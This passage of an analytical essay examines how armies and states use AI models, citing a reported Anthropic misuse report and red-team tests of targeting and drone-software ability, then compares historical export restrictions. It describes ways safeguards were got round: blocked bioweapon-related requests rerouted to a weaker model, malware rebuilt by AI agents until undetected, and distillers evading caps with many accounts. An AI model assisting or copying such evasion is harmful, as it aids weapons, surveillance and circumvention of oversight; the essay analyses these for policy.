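
Others with military aims used Claude itself. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse it had disrupted since the previous December. The report includes six weapons cases, according to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, with three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In one of the Chinese cases, described in The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*, a user built software for suppressing air defences and then changed the simulation to include 12 targets in Taiwan. Account information linked the user to the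 PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Another Chinese user prepared a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system intended for the navy.

The group in northern Yemen had fewer resources and relied on Claude more heavily. It used the model in place of specialist engineers to develop software for a guided rocket and a long-range missile. After a rocket test apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic said its safeguards had blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and that it had no evidence of a working weapon in the field. Anthropic also found people in Russia, probably freelancers, developing software for a swarm of attack drones.

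Intelligence services used Claude too. Russian-speaking hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole technology from drone suppliers. Anthropic connects them with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Microsoft has linked to Russian intelligence. The hackers had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malware and rebuild it if it was detected. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an operation linked to Iran that used Claude to compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces.

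Users got furthest in surveillance. In Mali, a consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million phones. Anthropic banned his account, but Mint's *Anthropic says Iran, Russia used Claude for weapons research* reports that the system was already running locally and beyond the company's full control. Closing an account does not remove software the model has already written. In China, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a religious-affairs intelligence office replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month.

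Anthropic attributes none of these cases to Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the restrictions on those models keep armies from using them. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about two months when the period ended in August, and its original restrictions did not cover conventional weapons. Anthropic can also report only the users it detected.

In one case, researchers with a state-backed grant wanted to alter chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, for work intended for a military research institute. Claude blocked the most sensitive requests, but the platform the researchers were using passed those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

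### Anthropic's tests of targeting and weapons tasks

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests how much current models could contribute to targeting and weapons work, comparing Claude models with open-weight ones, mainly Kimi K3.

The intelligence tests had three parts. In the first, models used social-media posts from two fictional protest movements to match accounts that belonged to the same person and to sort people by how much they would interest an investigator. In the second, they estimated where 6,000 real photographs had been taken, without tools or location data. In the third, they estimated where 1,697 anonymised Twitter users lived from a week of each person's posts. The models could search the web for this test, but a monitor rejected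 searches that quoted a post.

The weapons tests used a simulated small drone. Working without human help, models wrote flight software, saw the results of a limited number of simulated flights and revised their code. The three tasks were to reach a vehicle, drop a payload near a target and navigate when satellite positioning was unreliable.

| Test | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
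|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, median error | 37 km (Mythos Preview) | 385 km | 384 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% (Mythos Preview) | 16.7% | 9.9% |
| Home from a week of posts, median error | 20.1 km (Mythos Preview) | 26.4 km | 31.3 km |
| Simulated drone reaches the vehicle, all settings | 20% (Opus 5) | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Simulated drop within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 77% (Mythos Preview) | 53% | Under half |

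K3 was closest to the best models at ordinary investigative work. It sorted people about as well as Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and matched accounts about as well as the best models unless the account holders took care to hide the connection. It was furthest behind at writing software to guide a drone to a vehicle. When the simulation interfered with satellite positioning, K3's software left the drone more than 100 metres from its destination in every setting, though the best models also failed in the hardest settings.

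Speed matters as much as accuracy in the investigative tests. A typical set of posts ran to 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Security services hold far more material than their staff can examine, so a model somewhat worse than a good analyst could still let them watch more people.

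Anthropic called the open models' abilities concerning and said the whole field has them, not just Claude. It has an interest in both conclusions because it sells closed models and had just published an embarrassing list of its own customers' misuse. The results are also limited because the posts were artificial and the graphics were much simpler than reality. Several drone scores rest on few successes, so the difference between K3 and Sonnet 5 at reaching the vehicle means very little. Anthropic regards the scores as a minimum, since real users would have the internet and each other's help. That is reasonable for the software but not for the finished weapon, which has to work outside a simulation.

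Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for vetted customers, and they were far better than other Claude models at working out where photographs were taken. But Opus 5, from the line Anthropic sells to the public, wrote the best drone software. Anthropic had designed its access limits around hacking and biology, so they didn't withhold the model most useful for conventional weapons. It has since added classifiers that block weapons work, but expects them to be imperfect because ordinary engineering uses the same skills.

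### What a general model leaves out

Even if Moonshot published a perfect language model, a navy that wanted to track foreign ships would still have most of the work to do. It needs satellites, radar or aircraft to see the ships, and a language model provides none of these. It also needs thousands of its own recordings, which are usually secret, labelled by people who know what they show. Engineers have to connect the software to command networks that may be decades old. Crews then have to test it in bad weather and against jamming, and find out how it fails. Finally, commanders need doctrine, the agreed methods by which a force fights, to settle who may act on the software's advice and how quickly.

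*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2019) argues that China struggled to match American weapons, despite extensive spying and open trade in technology, because weapons have become so complex. To copy them, a country needs a wide base of industry, laboratories and test facilities, plus experience held by whole organisations. On this account, having the plans, or civilian technology that resembles the military kind, is not enough. Before the First World War, Germany could copy Britain's new battleships within a few years, but the American F-22 stealth fighter proved much harder for China to imitate. The argument extends MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about bomb designers from individuals to institutions.

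The evidence on AI partly supports them. The Yemeni group's rocket apparently failed even with Claude's help. The PLA's experts complained of small tests and unreliable results. Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces hardware testing and that materials and manufacturing remain important limits.

The reply is that general models shorten the work the Gillis considered hard to imitate. Much of an organisation's experience is knowing how to write control software, read test data and diagnose a failure, and the Yemeni group got some of this from Claude without having the engineers. A general model can also write the routine code that connects old systems, help label recordings and draft procedures. The Gillis wrote about ships and aircraft, which each country has to build one at a time, but anyone can copy working software, even if it may need changes for different equipment.

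The two sides are describing different parts of military work, and the cases in Anthropic's report show the same division. The surveillance system in Mali went into service, while Anthropic knows of no working weapon from the Yemeni project. Surveillance needs software and phone company data, which a government can demand. A missile also needs engines, materials and test flights. A general model should therefore greatly speed up surveillance, translation, hacking and planning, but speed up weapons development less. Small drones should fall somewhere in between because their parts are cheap and a failed test costs little.

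Withholding a model has a large effect only where the model is the main thing an army lacks and the open models are clearly not good enough. If the Gillis are right about a particular weapon, an army's main difficulties lie elsewhere, and keeping a model from it changes little. If their critics are right, the model matters, but a slightly weaker open model will also provide much of the help.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

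Developers can also refuse to let their own government use a model for certain purposes. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted its AI suppliers to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic, which had supplied Claude to the department, refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Mint reports that the department suspended work with the company over the refusal.

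In March it formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label keeps a company's products out of defence contracts, and officials had mainly associated it with suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim and did not decide whether the designations were lawful.

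The Pentagon makes a serious argument that Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what American soldiers may do, and that nobody elected Anthropic. It also argues that a commander cannot rely on a tool if its supplier might object halfway through an operation. Anthropic answered that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that the law had not kept up with what AI can do with data about ordinary people. The September tests give some support to the point about the law. A model that can link accounts and locate people in minutes would make it practical to carry out surveillance that was already lawful but took too many resources.

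A supplier may normally decline to sell something, and the Pentagon could have bought from another company, so using a security label against Anthropic over contract terms looks like a much stronger measure than the problem required. But Anthropic's refusal could not have kept these uses from the Pentagon for long. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, and American forces can download open-weight models like anyone else. A single company's refusal mainly makes a use less convenient and forces officials to defend it in public.

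The government remained interested in Anthropic's models after the dispute. Federal agencies were among the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June, after the Commerce Department had restricted it partly out of concern that exports might reach foreign military-intelligence users. The controls that Washington wanted Anthropic to apply to foreign armies and the limits it resented in its own contracts both depend on the developer keeping the model on a service and deciding what people may do with it. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, it could not have stopped either the Yemeni group or the Pentagon from using the model.

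### Which military uses a developer can delay

Partial release is unlikely to delay office and staff work. Translation, summaries, document drafting, routine programming and medical records make up much of what the PLA has asked for, and models that anyone can download already do them well. The same is true of routine surveillance, where Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models on several tests. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee have concluded that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in areas such as hacking (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

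A developer can plausibly delay uses that depend on the very best model and need no special equipment. The clearest example is writing exploits for well-defended software. If GLM-5.3's lag is typical, an army without access to the leading American systems has to wait about four months or develop the skill itself. Another example is working out where an ordinary photograph was taken, where Mythos Preview's typical error was about a tenth of K3's. The delay will still be short for a state with good AI laboratories of its own.

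Small forces and armed groups are easier to delay than large states. The Yemeni group had no evident alternative to a hosted model as capable as Claude, and the open model in Anthropic's tests was much worse at the kind of programming the group needed. Blocking weapons work on hosted services could delay such a group by months, but only if all the leading services do it, since a single exception was enough for the chikungunya researchers.

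Nobody has measured how quickly open models are catching up at weapons software, as UK AISI has for hacking. Anthropic could repeat its drone tests on each new open model and publish the lag, beginning with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released a month after the first results. Partial release will probably do least to delay the recognition software that runs on the drone itself. The PLA's researchers build it by shrinking specialised image models to fit small chips, so they don't need a frontier language model.

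## Earlier attempts to export a reduced or sealed technology

Long before AI, governments and armies bought deliberately limited foreign technology, mostly from the United States. The cases are more mixed than either side of the argument over partial release suggests, partly because suppliers had different aims. Those who think withholding is futile can point to the export encryption of the 1990s, and those who believe in it can point to a fighter aircraft whose buyers never got its source code.

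### The blurred GPS signal

The US military runs the GPS satellites, and anyone with a receiver can use the civilian signal for free. For about ten years, under a policy called Selective Availability, the military deliberately degraded that signal and kept the accurate one for itself. A GPS receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive, so small, changing errors in the satellites' timing caused errors in position. Lopez reported in FlightGlobal in May 2000 that civilian positions were accurate to about 100 metres with the degradation on and to 10 metres or better without it.

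Engineers got around the blurred civilian signal with a method called differential GPS. A receiver at a known location compares its true position with the one the satellites give it, then broadcasts the difference. Other receivers nearby have almost the same error and can subtract it. The government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points* put the accuracy of this method at 1 to 7 metres, so a civilian with the blurred signal and a correction got a more accurate position than someone with the clean signal alone. Federal agencies ran some of the correction stations, for aircraft and ships, to remove an error the military had introduced.

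President Clinton ended the degradation of the civilian GPS signal at midnight on 1 May 2000. The White House's *Statement by the President Regarding the United States’ Decision to Stop Degrading* (2000) stressed the benefit to civilian users. The accompanying *GPS SA Factsheet* gives as another reason that the military had shown it could degrade the signal over one region without affecting it elsewhere. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next satellites without the worldwide degradation feature, according to *Selective Availability*, an official GPS page.

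The United States gave up a restriction on all users, which had stopped working, but could still restrict service in a particular place only because it ran the satellites. A developer that hosts its model can also loosen a rule for all its customers and still close one account.

### Encryption with short keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit in the key's length doubles the number to try. US law classed most encryption products as munitions, as a National Academies study explained in 1996, so companies needed permission to export them. Many sold strong encryption at home and a version with a 40-bit key abroad.

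A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which was already too few to prevent an exhaustive search in 1995. That year, members of a mailing list for privacy activists split the search among roughly 300 PCs and found a key in three weeks, according to *On 40-bit encryption*, a participant's account. The security company RSA then offered $1,000 for breaking a 40-bit challenge. Goldberg (1997), a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had done it in just under three and a half hours.

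Officials raised the limit to 56 bits, which made the search 65,536 times longer. At Goldberg's speed, and with the same luck, it would have taken about 26 years. But other people had more computers, and by the participant's account a group broke a 56-bit key within months in 1997. By 2000, breaking one took less than a day.

The government also tried a different restriction, *key escrow*, under which companies could use strong encryption if a government-certified third party kept a spare key. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* reports that privacy, security and economic objections had defeated the idea by 1997. Foreign competition was also growing, and by one industry count, companies in 35 other countries were selling 805 encryption products at the end of the decade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration announced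 in September 1999 that it would allow exports with keys of any length, with some exceptions, and issued the rules in January 2000.

The history *export control* judges the encryption export rules "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography, inside the United States as well as abroad. Many Americans used the weak international version of their web browser because getting the strong one was a nuisance. If officials mainly wanted ordinary traffic to stay readable, the policy worked for several years. But the 40-bit limit did nothing to keep strong encryption from a hostile government, which could write its own software or buy some elsewhere. The limit mostly harmed people who had no particular reason to hide anything and used whatever encryption came with the product.

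### Chips cut down for China

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule limited a chip's computing performance and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market that stayed within the rule.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes what DeepSeek found when it trained its V3 model on these chips. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. It had also reduced the chip's performance at very precise arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but not much for AI. DeepSeek did much of its training with eight-bit numbers, so it hardly needed that precision.

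The slower links were a handicap, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around them in several ways. They put eight fast network cards in each machine to make up some of the lost speed. They avoided a common way of splitting a model across chips because it needs constant communication, and they arranged the work so that chips calculated while data was in transit. They also changed the model. V3 contains many specialised parts, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. If all eight were in different machines, the token's data would cross the slow network eight times, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four machines.

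These repairs worked, although they used up to 20 of the processing units on each chip to move data instead of calculating. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That widely quoted figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, so it understates what a newcomer would have to spend.

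DeepSeek found it much harder to get round the limit on the number of chips. Its network design could have connected 16,384, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Engineers can make up for a slow link with better software, and publish that software for others to use, but software can't replace the 14,000 chips that DeepSeek was unable to buy.

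The US government closed the gap in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using link speed as a test and added a limit on performance density, which is computing performance relative to chip size. Officials said this would cover the H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. The H800 had been legal to export for about a year, and the new rule could not recover chips already in China. DeepSeek published V3, which was trained on H800s, fourteen months after the rule.

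Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more capable chip that Nvidia had not weakened for China but that was no longer its newest. The United States had moved from allowing the sale of a reduced version of its best chip to allowing the sale of a complete older one, which is close to staged release.

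The US terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China included testing by an outside laboratory, a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States, and a cap on Chinese sales at half of what American customers bought (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). By May 2026 officials had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). The approved buyers included Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed as linked to the Chinese military since January 2025 (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*), so parts of the government apparently disagreed about which buyers were dangerous.

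China then restricted the chips as well. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler as saying in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when deliveries began in August, Chinese-made chips had already taken most of the market. Beijing was limiting imports to encourage the use of Chinese-made chips, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s.

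The Chinese chips do not seem to be a full substitute for American ones, since Chinese companies have rented American chips abroad. The November rule on remote access targeted these rentals. It requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

### Welded reactors and missing source code

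A supplier can also deliver a complete product with part of it sealed off from the buyer. Under AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, Australia plans to build nuclear-powered submarines with British reactors. The reactors will arrive as sealed, welded units that need no refuelling, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *International agreements*. DTR's *AUKUS Round Up* (2026) estimates that the first Australian submarine would not need new fuel until the early 2070s, by which time it would be due for retirement.

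The fuel is highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. Australia gets the propulsion without having to handle the fuel while the submarine is in service, and the agreement forbids it to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Pearls and Irritations' *AUKUS infrastructure, part 5*, a critical commentary, objects that Australia must dispose of the fuel itself after the submarine retires, with no provision for returning it. Australia would then hold the material, and the only remaining protections would be its promise not to reprocess and the difficulty of building a reprocessing plant.

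The critic prefers a French design that runs on low-enriched uranium and is refueled during a major overhaul every ten years. This is a kind of substitute, but it would not undermine the restriction, because low-enriched fuel is much less useful for weapons. The seal has no track record yet. Rolls-Royce had seven naval reactors under construction in Derby in 2026, according to Army Technology's *SSN AUKUS nuclear reactors well in production* (2026), but none is in an Australian submarine.

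Eight countries helped pay for the development of the F-35, an American stealth fighter, and several wanted its source code, the readable form of its software. The aircraft carries only compiled code, which its computers can run but people can hardly read. Without the source code, a buyer can fly the aircraft but would find it very hard to change how it identifies a new enemy radar, for example, or to add a weapon of its own.

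Britain had threatened not to buy up to 138 F-35s if it could not maintain and upgrade them without American involvement, according to a Reuters story, *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*. The two governments reached an agreement on technology in 2006, but in November 2009 the official in charge of the programme's international affairs said the United States would not give the code to anyone, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*. The Pentagon instead planned an American facility that would write upgrades and distribute them to the partners. Britain bought the aircraft anyway, and the United States is not publicly known to have released the full code since.

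Israel was not one of the eight F-35 partner countries and got a different offer. StrategyPage's *F-35 Tries To Keep Its Secrets* (2009) reports that American engineers would add Israeli software to the American package. AI companies do something similar when they let customers fine-tune a model through an API, since the customer supplies the data and the company keeps the weights.

### Nuclear locks and advice to France

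Bucknall and colleagues cite the United States' decision to share the basic design of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union as a precedent for cooperation between rivals. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. By that account, the Soviets received the idea but no hardware. Their engineers could have thought of it themselves, and it is hard to say how much it changed their weapons. American dealings with allies are better documented and were rather different.

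In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to fit coded locks to every American nuclear weapon stationed with NATO commands. His order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), covered weapons meant for both American and allied forces. The allies had weapons close at hand but could not use them without a code from Washington, so the arrangement transferred no know-how. It resembles Shevlane's suggestion of encrypted weights that work only with a secret key, except that the Americans also kept guards on the weapons.

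France received know-how from the United States. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) uses declassified documents to trace France's December 1969 request to the Pentagon for help with missiles. In 1971 the Nixon administration settled on "minimal" aid. It would help with nuclear safety, export computers and make existing French missiles more reliable, but would not help develop new ones.

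The French were soon asking about smaller warheads and submarine missiles. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wanted to keep them interested for diplomatic reasons, and discussed "negative guidance", in which Americans would look at French plans and say only what was wrong with them. This got round laws against sharing weapon designs, but telling someone that a design is wrong still gives them information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can in principle pick out one possibility from about a million, if the person asking knows which questions to ask. DeepSeek got similar help when it had Claude grade answers. It is not clear when the French began to receive negative guidance. By June 1975, four years after the "minimal" decision, President Ford had authorised help with hardening missiles and information on multiple re-entry vehicles, which let one missile carry several warheads.

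The supplier relaxed this restriction without anyone having broken it, because it wanted something from the recipient and each further request went only a little beyond the last. An AI company faces the same pressure when a large customer asks for slightly more than its current tier allows.

### Why some restrictions lasted

| Restriction | Substitute for the withheld part | Who held that part | Could recipients work it out or make up for it? | How long it lasted |
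|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred GPS signal | Corrections from ground stations | US military | Yes, by measuring the error | About 10 years |
| 40-bit encryption | Foreign products | The published mathematics was open to all | Yes, by trying every key | Abandoned in stages by 2000 |
| H800 chip | Extra network cards, better software | Nvidia | Mostly, but not the limit on numbers | About a year |
| F-35 source code | None on offer to most buyers | US government and contractors | Only with great effort, from the compiled code | Since at least 2009 |
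| Sealed reactor | A French design with less dangerous fuel | Australia, inside a welded unit | Not without a reprocessing plant | No reactor delivered yet |
| Locks on NATO weapons | None for allies without their own bomb | United States | Not publicly known | Decades |

Most of the failures occurred because buyers could get the missing part elsewhere. The restrictions became an inconvenience and then a commercial disadvantage for American companies, which lobbied against them. The F-35's buyers had no comparable aircraft available, so they accepted terms that some of them disliked.

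A supplier's control over a technology gives only limited protection. The US military controlled every GPS satellite, but its degradation of the civilian signal still failed because users could measure the error from the ground. That control later let the military replace the restriction with a narrower one. Control protects best when the recipient also continues to depend on the supplier. An F-35 gradually becomes less useful without American upgrades, so a partner that took its software apart would risk losing more than it gained.

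Whether recipients can work out the missing part depends on what it is. They could find the GPS error or a short encryption key with little effort, because each was a single unknown quantity. Enriched uranium is a material, so they cannot obtain it by studying a reactor. The F-35's code falls between these cases, because skilled people can partly reconstruct a program from its compiled form. UK AISI now tests AI models on that task, so this kind of protection may not hold up as well as it has.

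The comparison is seriously flawed because the restrictions that lasted bound allies, who had signed agreements and wanted to stay on good terms with the United States, while those that failed applied to the whole world or to China. Australia is unlikely to cut open a reactor even if it could do so easily, so its compliance will not show that a seal would stop a hostile state. The chip controls are the only case here in which the recipient was a determined rival. The limit on chip quality failed within about a year, but the limit on quantity still hurt China.

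### Where software differs

A limit on quantity has no equivalent for published weights. DeepSeek needed 2,048 chips, each of which someone had to make and ship, but weights can be copied freely, so the only shortage is of machines to run them. Caps on requests to a hosted model are closer to a quantity limit, though distillers evaded them by opening thousands of accounts.

Someone who opened a sealed reactor would get only that reactor's fuel, and inspectors could see the broken weld. Altering an open-weight model leaves no such trace, and once one altered copy is posted, anyone can download the model without the restriction.

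The F-35's source code looks like an exception, since it has stayed restricted for many years. StrategyPage put it at about 8 million lines, small enough to fit on a thumb drive. The restriction has lasted because the United States never handed the code over, so the case supports keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers, but not publishing them with limits attached. The comparison is imperfect because a hosted model's answers can be used to train a competing model, whereas flying an F-35 does not teach its owner how to write its software.

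Export encryption is the nearest match to an open-weight model with a skill removed, because users received complete software that was deliberately weak in one respect. But a 40-bit key had an exact strength, so anyone could calculate the cost of trying every possible key and see years ahead that falling computer prices would make it trivial. Moonshot has not published a comparable cost for restoring the hacking skill that its filter removed.
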